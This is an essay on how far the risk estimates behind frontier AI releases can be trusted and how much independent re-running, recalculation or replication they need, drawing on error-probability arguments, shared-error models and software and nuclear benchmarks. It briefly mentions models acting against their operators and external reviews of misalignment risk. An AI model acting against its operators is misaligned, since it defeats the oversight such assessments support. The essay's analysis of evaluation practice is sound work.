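# How much independent replication the risk calculations behind frontier AI deployment should get

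## What it means to reproduce a risk calculation

Before releasing a model, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence estimate how likely it is to cause severe harm. For instance, it might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might act against its operators in ways nobody intended. If the company judges the risk low enough, it releases the model. But the company earns money from the release, and its staff can make mistakes, so someone has to decide whether an outsider should redo the estimate first.

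In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this second judgment "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If the judgment was wrong, those safeguards may have been too weak.

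The people who act on a risk estimate are usually not the people who made it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. They need to know whether the estimate is right, and the best way to check depends on what might be wrong with it.

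### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as newer ones overtake older ones.

A risk estimate states how likely a severe harm is. It can be a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million. An estimate can also be a word. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Words are harder to recheck than numbers, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risk is "low".

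A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or assessment. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

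A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to name its objective, the conditions under which it holds, its claims and the evidence for them. Nuclear and aviation companies have written safety cases for decades, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still treated them as an aspiration for AI. A calculation or measurement in a safety case is safety-critical if an error in it could lead to a wrong decision to deploy.

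### Four kinds of check

In a review, an outsider reads the argument and the evidence but does not redo the analysis. A good reader can find a conclusion that goes further than its evidence, or a test that measures the wrong thing, such as a hacking exercise that rewards puzzle-solving more than real attack skills. But the reader cannot find a bug in the software, because the documents describe what the developer meant to do and would look the same if the software did something else.

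In a re-run, an outsider repeats the analysis with the same data and method. For an AI test, this means giving the same model the same prompts and scoring the answers the same way. A re-run can reveal a mistyped figure, a result that came from one lucky run, or a number that depends on a software setting nobody wrote down. But if the method is faulty, the re-run will produce the same faulty answer. This is a shared error, a mistake that affects two calculations because they have a common source.

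In an independent recalculation, an outsider answers the same question from the same basic inputs, using their own method or tools. Two programmers who write scoring software separately will often make different mistakes, so their results will disagree and someone will look for the cause. Comparing their results is unlikely to reveal errors in the inputs, though, because both programmers used the same ones.

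In a replication with new data, an outsider gathers fresh evidence and tests whether the conclusion holds. This is the direct way to find out whether the original evidence was unrepresentative. It can also be the hardest to interpret, because a different result may come from an error in either study or from chance.

The industry sorts these checks differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from a body whose member firms develop frontier models, separates confirmation from robustness. In a confirmation assessment, the outsider takes the developer's framework as given and asks whether the developer carried it out properly and drew sound conclusions. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use methods of their own choosing, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would. (The Forum's remaining category, supplementation, covers experts who help the developer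 with its own tests, which adds expertise but is not normally a check on anything.)

Checks up to and including a re-run count as confirmation, while checks from recalculation onward test robustness. "Confirmation" is therefore a broad term. A developer could truthfully announce that an external evaluator (an outside organisation that tests its models or examines its risk estimates) had confirmed its assessment, whether the evaluator had re-run every test or only read a document.

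The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or past one might benefit from robustness work as well. It also advises re-running results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. If a regulator or a company made this advice binding, it would be a trigger, meaning a condition that requires a further independent check when it is met.

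### "Reproduce" and "replicate"

The words "reproduce" and "replicate" are used inconsistently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces the confusion in computing to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, which he thought a clerk could check. In the same tradition, "replicating" meant writing new software from the published description. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, adopted nearly the opposite definitions, then swapped them in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A computing paper with a "results replicated" badge from 2019 therefore passed a different check from one with the same badge from 2021.

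The terminology for checking research is converging. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserved "reproducibility" for work that reuses the original data and code, and "replicability" for studies that collect their own data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) keeps that distinction and adds "robustness" for applying a different reasonable analysis to the same data. The center, a nonprofit that promotes open research, concedes that it misnamed its own "Reproducibility Projects", which collected new data. AI companies have not yet adopted this usage. What the Frontier Model Forum calls "replication testing" is reproduction under both definitions, and its "robustness" is much broader than the center's.

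People in policy debates often use "independent replication" loosely, and it can mean any of three checks. It is clearer to call a check a "re-run" if it uses the same data and method, a "recalculation" if it uses the same inputs and a different method, and a "replication" if it uses new data.

### One test, checked four ways

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into simulated computer networks, and sets the limit at a 10 percent success rate. The model succeeds on 12 tasks, or 6 percent, so it passes with a margin of 4 percentage points. The margin is the distance between the calculated result and the limit.

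Now suppose one thing is wrong. The scoring script might check only the model's final message for a stolen password, and in 14 runs the model got the password but saved it to a file, so the true score is 26 of 200, or 13 percent. The developer might have taken most of the tasks from puzzle competitions, while the model succeeds at realistic break-ins a quarter of the time. Or the script and the tasks might be fine, but the limit is too high.

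| Who checks | Script misses 14 successes | Mostly puzzle tasks | Limit too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Sees nothing wrong | Can see the problem | Can see the problem |
| Re-runner | Gets about 12 | Gets about 12 | Gets about 12; model passes |
| Recalculator | Gets 26 | Gets 12, perhaps with a hint | Gets 12; model passes |
| Team with new tasks | Gets about 13 percent, cause unclear | Gets about 25 percent | Gets about 6 percent; model passes |

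Someone who re-runs the faulty script comes away reassured, which is arguably worse than no check at all. The Forum notes that outsiders who follow the documented procedure may find implementation errors. A re-runner who rebuilds the scoring from the written description, or just reads some of the transcripts, might well notice the saved passwords. Either step starts to turn the re-run into a recalculation.

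In the puzzle case, someone who recalculates the score will see a hint of the problem only if they break it down by type of task. Suppose 40 of the 200 tasks were realistic, and the model solved 10 of those and 2 of the other 160. The breakdown shows 25 percent against about 1 percent, while recomputing the average shows only 6 percent. A team that runs new tasks will likewise find the problem only if it chooses the tasks itself, because another 200 tasks in the same mix would give about 6 percent again.

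Even if nothing is wrong, the new team should not expect to get exactly 12 successes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Rerunning the original tasks measures accuracy on the fixed set, while new tasks bear on the broader accuracy. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, says that a valid standard error for the broader accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here that is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 2.7 to 9.3 percent. The second set of tasks has its own sampling error, so anything from about 3 to 21 successes would be compatible with the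 first result, and 21 is over the limit.

The result also depends on the choice of formula. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable when successes are rare, runs from 3.5 to 10.2 percent on the same data. If the developer requires the whole range to lie below 10 percent, the model passes by one textbook method and fails by another, even though both calculations are correct. A reviewer would discover this only by redoing the calculation.

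Suppose the developer set the 10 percent limit by assuming that an attacker tries only once. An attacker who tries twenty times, with a 6 percent chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.94²⁰, about 71 percent. (This assumes that every task gives the same chance. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and never the other 188, repeated tries don't help. A re-runner could find out which is the case by running each task several times.) Everyone who only recomputes the success rate compares it with the same 10 percent. Only the reader's job includes asking where the 10 percent came from. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to justify its thresholds as well as show that the model stays below them. The four checks therefore can't be ranked so that each one includes those below it.

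Social scientists have measured how much the results of such checks differ in practice. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a programme in which 865 researchers rechecked claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Re-runs matched the original results precisely for 54 percent of 143 papers and at least approximately for 74 percent. With new data, 49 percent of 164 papers held up.

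In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) report on recalculations of 100 studies, with each study's data given to at least five analysts. Of the analysts' conclusions, 74 percent agreed with the original, but only 34 percent of their effect sizes fell within a narrow tolerance of the original effect size. The team had already dropped any study whose published result it could not reproduce by the published procedure, so this disagreement arose in studies that had passed something like a re-run. The percentages should not carry over to AI, because a pass-or-fail test probably leaves an analyst fewer choices than survey data do.

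### How many, how independent, how much

People who call for "independent replication" of a risk estimate tend to treat three questions as one: how many checks there should be, how independent the checkers are, and how much of the argument the checks cover.

Coverage is the easiest to overlook. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the conclusion about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, two of which split into four sub-claims each. A test like the one above would support perhaps one sub-claim. One of the eight claims is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, which no one can check by re-running a single score. A checker who looks only at the conclusion can also miss a disagreement partway through the argument. METR, a nonprofit external evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's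 Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A checker can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR (2026) took no payment for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but the public would not learn of a review that a developer had vetoed. I think the reliance on Anthropic's report is the more serious limit,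 because the reviewers had no separate way to discover what the company had left out or got wrong.

The number of checks means little until the other two questions are answered. METR published these three documents within three weeks, but only one was a review of the misalignment argument. In the 200-task example, if five outsiders each ran the developer's faulty script, all five would report about 12 successes.

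## Why the chance of error limits how low a risk estimate can be trusted

A scoring bug that turns 13 percent into 6 percent understates the risk by about half. If a developer claims a risk of one in a billion, an undetected mistake can leave out almost all of the real risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calculates how much the chance of such a mistake should change a risk estimate.

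An analyst who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has assumed that the analysis contains no serious mistake. The analyst can allow for mistakes in parts of the argument, for instance by adding a backup, but can't fully allow for the whole argument being wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the analyst has calculated P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The person deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of X whether or not the argument is sound.

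Since the argument is either sound or flawed, the laws of probability connect the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk the analyst calculated, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. This breakdown is indisputable. The remaining premise, that the second term is usually larger when the calculated risk is very low, is empirical.

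In their example, the analyst reports a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Even if the analyst reported that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million, because only the first term would be zero.

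If a second argument has the same flaw rate and is fully independent of the first, the probability that both are flawed is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The second term then drops to one in a billion, and the total to about two in a billion. The reduction is smaller if the arguments share a mistake. The table repeats the calculation for other reported risks.

| Reported risk | Total with one argument | Total with two independent arguments |
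|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion |

A second argument barely reduces the total risk when the reported risk is one in a hundred, but cuts it 500-fold when the reported risk is one in a billion. A third would only halve that smaller total, from two in a billion to one in a billion. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while the same extra chance of a house fire is too small to justify an afternoon's work.

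The two-in-a-billion figure assumes that the chance of catastrophe stays at one in a thousand after both arguments fail. Someone who learned that two good safety arguments were both wrong might reasonably put that chance higher. If it were one in ten, the total risk would be about one in ten million.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model (which bodies to include, and their positions, speeds and masses), and a calculation that works the model through. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's physics is wrong in detail but fine for most asteroids. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so

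P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Their example of a failed calculation is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software gave the impulse from small thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigators assumed newton-seconds. Their trajectory calculations therefore understated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. After nine months, the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. The investigators estimated its lowest altitude at 57 kilometres, and it needed at least 80 to survive.

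The navigators estimated the spacecraft's path in three ways, and the estimate that used only Doppler data (shifts in the frequency of the radio signal) kept putting it closer to the planet than the others did. The board told the team flying the next Mars lander to compare its main projections with ones from other navigation methods. That is sound advice, but the orbiter's team already had a warning from such a comparison and continued the flight without resolving the discrepancy.

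The model used to predict the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, was wrong. The designers expected five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics involved, but they counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and neglected the reactions of the lithium-7, which added greatly to the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Repeating the calculation with the same list of reactions would have given about six megatons again.

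Ord and colleagues illustrate a failed theory with Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which seems to be the wrong example. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball cooling from a molten state and calculated its age from how temperature rises with depth. He got between 24 and 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. The true age is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues attribute his error to radioactivity, a source of heat that nobody knew about.

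*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) rejects the explanation that Kelvin went wrong by leaving out radioactive heat. In his model, only heat from roughly the outer 100 kilometres could reach the surface in 100 million years, so adding radioactive heat would barely have changed his answer. His mistake was to assume that heat moves through the interior only by conduction, which is a model failure. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the deep rock slowly flows, it can keep the surface warm for two or three billion years. *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (Stevenson, 2010) gives the same diagnosis.

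Kelvin's theory failure concerned the Sun. Nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion, so he calculated that the Sun could have shone for no more than 100 million years. That roughly agreed with his wrong estimate of the Earth's age, which probably made him more confident in both.

Perry wrote that there was no hope of finding an error in Kelvin's arithmetic, and he was right. Kelvin's calculation still gives 24 to 96 million years for the age of the Earth when it uses the best modern measurements. Rerunning the same model, even with new software, can fix only calculation errors. An outsider who also builds a new model may catch a model failure, as Perry did, but will normally rely on the same theory as everyone else in the field.

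Suppose the one in a thousand chance of a flaw divides equally among theory, model and calculation. A perfect recalculation of the same model removes a third of that chance, which lowers the total risk in the example from about one in a million to about one in 1.5 million. Further recalculations don't lower it any more. A fully independent argument brought the same total down to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues write that replication, rival theories and teams of devil's advocates could cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Much of that reduction must come from the rival theories, unless most mistakes are slips in calculation.

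### How often arguments fail

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used retraction rates for scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest error, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

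To estimate how often people make arithmetic mistakes, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. Studies found errors in about 5 percent of drug administrations, and 15 to 40 percent of those errors were wrong doses, so staff got the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation. They count about 30 steps in one collider safety paper. At one in a thousand per step, an argument of that length has about a 3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

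They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, apparently miscopied this as one in ten articles rather than 11 percent of results.

Newer figures are no more comforting. In the Center for Open Science's 2026 programme, about a quarter of the social science papers that were re-run gave results that didn't match the published ones even approximately, though a mismatch doesn't necessarily overturn a paper's conclusion. For mathematics, the essayist Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, reports mathematicians' guesses that one result in 333 and one paper in 100 are flawed.

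*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed published estimates of threats to humanity, including two teams' estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both teams used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Checking either team's multiplication would not have revealed the error, because the difference came from how they read the historical record.

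The borrowed error rates all come from ordinary work. A safety assessment that many experts have read may well have a lower rate, though it is hard to say how much lower. Johnson reports that a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, burst during a test in 2007. The director of the American laboratory that built it said that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces". Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in a complicated argument therefore seems generous to the analyst.

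### Objections

The most troublesome term is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. When Schneier (2009) posted the paper's abstract on a security blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, one commenter objected that this number is nearly impossible to determine, and another called the answers illustrative but "utterly uninformative". They have a point, because the result depends almost entirely on this number, which nobody has measured. In the one-in-a-billion example, setting it at one in ten gives a total risk of about one in 10,000, while setting it at one in a million gives about two in a billion.

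Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are out of reach, so they ask how small the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues' example uses a limit of one in ten million a year. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 10,000. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, it must be below one in a million. The developer then has to give reasons for believing the chance is that low. This is a sound objection to taking the reported figure at face value, but it doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

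Several of Schneier's commenters also pointed out that a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. If someone publishes a bad proof that unicorns will not impale anybody, people are still safe from unicorns. The formula already allows for this by multiplying the chance of a flaw by the chance of harm given the flaw. Johnson distinguishes the estimate of the risk from the ceiling on it, which depends mostly on the chance of a flaw. In the example, the ceiling is about one in a thousand and the estimate is about one in a million.

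Gwern's evidence suggests that arguments can be wrong much more often than their conclusions. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* reportedly found that most new results were true, though perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. But Gwern also quotes Sandberg's doubt that people who assess risks share mathematicians' intuition for what is true, an intuition the Castle Bravo designers lacked.

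Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a mistake should raise a very low risk estimate. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, a mistake can have overstated it by one in a billion at most, but could have understated it by almost any amount up to certainty. Some critics accept the uncertainty but object that it should not raise the estimate, because a mistake could just as well have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues agree for estimates in general, but not for very low ones. The total risk rises whenever the probability of disaster if the calculation is flawed, P(X|not A), is larger than the probability if it is sound, P(X|A), which here is one in a billion.

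The chance of error also limits how far a near-certainty can be trusted. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the race is even in that case, the incumbent's real chance is about 99.5 percent.

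The next objection is that the argument would forbid everything. One of Schneier's commenters invented the "pencilet", a theory on which dropping a pencil hard enough turns all matter into pencil. Allow a one in 10,000 chance that the physicists' case against pencilets is wrong, and a one in ten chance that pencilets are then real, and dropping a pencil has a one in 100,000 chance of killing six billion people. (The commenter put the expected deaths in the millions. They come to 60,000.)

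Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This answer works for the pencil but helps less with a danger that has a half-plausible mechanism, because they give no test of how plausible a mechanism must be before the risks stop cancelling. They add that their method could go wrong only if decision theory itself were flawed. This part of the reply fails, because a critic can accept decision theory and still reject a made-up probability of one in ten.

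*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, answers the objection differently. It argues that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, and the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair, but it also means that the formula matters only when a developer claims a risk so low that it is smaller than the second term. A correction of one in a million barely changes an estimate of 5 percent.

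Finally, Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be mistaken, and they calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that one in a billion should stand. The estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. At 99 percent doubt, it would be about eleven times the reported figure. Their argument therefore survives this doubt, but their claim that even serious doubt changes the one-in-a-million estimate by no more than a factor of ten holds only up to about 90 percent.

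The 2008 text misnames the spacecraft as the Mars Climate Observer. In the reply about whether uncertainty could raise or lower the estimate, Ord and colleagues once wrote P(X|A) where they must have meant P(X|not A). The text also makes a mistake about Kelvin, but correcting it only changes that example from an error in theory to an error in the model. None of these mistakes affects the conclusion.

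## When a second calculation shares the errors of the first

In the one-in-a-billion example, adding a second safety argument cut the total risk 500-fold only because the two arguments' errors were independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) defines two events as independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Two calculations therefore have independent errors if finding a mistake in one gives no reason to suspect the other.

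Two risk calculations can share errors even when they come from unconnected organisations. Both organisations may test a model on the same public set of hacking puzzles, and if the puzzles measure the wrong thing, both will get the wrong answer. Two engineers at one company who each design their own tasks may well share fewer mistakes, although they both work for an employer that wants to release the model. Hiring an outsider removes that cause of shared error but leaves the others in place.

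Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in its risk-assessment handbook that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the sealing packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which had similar seals despite their different power sources.

### Where shared errors come from

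Shared data are the easiest source of shared errors to recognise. Anything missing from the developer's transcripts will be missing from every analysis of them. Using the same method has a similar effect, even on separate data. For example, two teams that each report only an average success rate will both overlook a model that fails at most tasks but excels at the dangerous ones.

Shared training is harder to spot, because people who learned the same things can make the same mistake without meeting. Four of the 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers.

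Shared incentives push the errors of separate evaluators in the same direction. If two evaluators both hope for the developer's next contract, each may settle doubtful points in the developer's favour.

The last source of shared error is knowing the first answer. People tend to stop looking for mistakes once their result matches the one they expected. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise on burst steam-generator tubes with an "open" phase, in which analysts recalculated after seeing the experimental results, and their calculations improved. Those analysts had seen a measurement, but an evaluator who has seen a developer's estimate can drift towards it just as easily when it is wrong. An easy remedy is for the evaluator to commit to a result before seeing the developer's.

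### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared failures. They split the probability Q that a component fails into an independent part and a part with a common cause:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

In this beta-factor model, a common cause disables every component in the group at once. The same formula works for calculations. Let p be the chance that a calculation is flawed, and b the fraction of flaws that every checker would share. The chance that all n calculations are flawed is then approximately

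bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

If the flaw rate is one in a thousand and b = 0.1, the shared term is one in 10,000. For two calculations, the independent term is 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. Both calculations are therefore flawed in about one case in 10,000, compared with one in a million if they were fully independent. Adding a third calculation shrinks only the independent term, which is already less than 1 percent of the total.

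| Shared fraction b | Two calculations both flawed | Three calculations all flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

In the one-in-a-billion example, a second argument with b = 0.1 would lower the total risk to about one in ten million, instead of two in a billion, which is still ten times lower than with a single argument. Halving the shared fraction to 0.05 would nearly halve the remaining chance of a joint flaw, while hiring a third team would lower it by less than 1 percent. The money for a third team would usually do more good if the second team used it to write its own tasks.

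A third checker helps more when each calculation is less reliable. If one calculation in ten is flawed (p = 0.1) and the share of flaws common to all the calculations (b) is still 0.1, two calculations are both flawed about 1.8 percent of the time, and three are all flawed about 1.1 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, extra checkers stop helping much once b is well above p.

The weakest assumption is that a shared flaw makes every checker wrong. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method, which gives separate probabilities to failures of two components, three components and so on. To see why this matters, suppose checkers share nothing except the difficulty of the problem. One problem in 100 is hard, each checker gets a hard problem wrong one time in ten, and nobody gets an easy one wrong. Each checker is still wrong on one problem in 1,000, and two are both wrong on one in 10,000,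 just as in the beta-factor example. But three are all wrong on only one in 100,000, so the third checker cuts the risk tenfold. Someone who knows only how often pairs of checkers fail together can't tell whether a third is worth paying for.

The formula also counts two flawed calculations as a failure even if they give different answers. In practice, a disagreement would probably make someone look for the cause. Shared errors are more dangerous because they make the two calculations agree, which gives no one a reason to look.

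Nobody knows b for risk estimates, and measuring it may be impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. To tell whether both estimates in a pair are flawed one time in 10,000 or one time in a million, researchers would need tens of thousands of pairs and would have to know which estimates were wrong.

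### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have tested independence at failure rates they can measure. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs.

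However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all occurred at both universities, so programmers working 3,000 miles apart still made some of the same mistakes.

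Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the student programmers' methods casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small, and pointed to a UCLA study in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted faults in the code but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make programs fail together, as many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion about independence, and one of their critics had taken part in it.

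*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on that study, explains why engineers had expected better results. Backup hardware works well because parts wear out at different times, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the start.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case on independence, but one objection is stronger for risk estimates than it was for missiles. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, pointed out that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but a company whose two risk estimates disagree can delay the release. The Airbus A310 used two programs in this way to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the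 system disconnected, and the crew could still land.

Using separate versions still reduced failures in the experiment. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the original specification, 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the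 smallest circle that contains them.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times, so voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared. Ron and colleagues also stress that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. This is weaker evidence for voting than it sounds, because 27 of the 48 programs were flawless, and 10,296 of the trios that never failed contained at least two of them, which guaranteed a correct majority.

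Both experiments give a rough idea of b, because a three-way vote eliminates most unshared errors but few shared ones. About 6 percent of the average student program's failures remained after the vote, compared with about a third for the AI-written programs. That comparison covers only one programming task, and the AI programs failed less often to begin with, so the errors they did make may have been the harder ones to avoid.

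### Many teams, one reactor

Assessing risk takes more judgement than writing a short program. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave several teams the same problems to find out how uncertain risk assessments of nuclear plants were. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews the four exercises, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and the sequences of events that lead to an accident.

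In the exercise on common causes, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). They had to identify, model and quantify the ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together. The exercise on human error was larger, with fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, 1988). The teams came from industry, electricity companies and licensing bodies.

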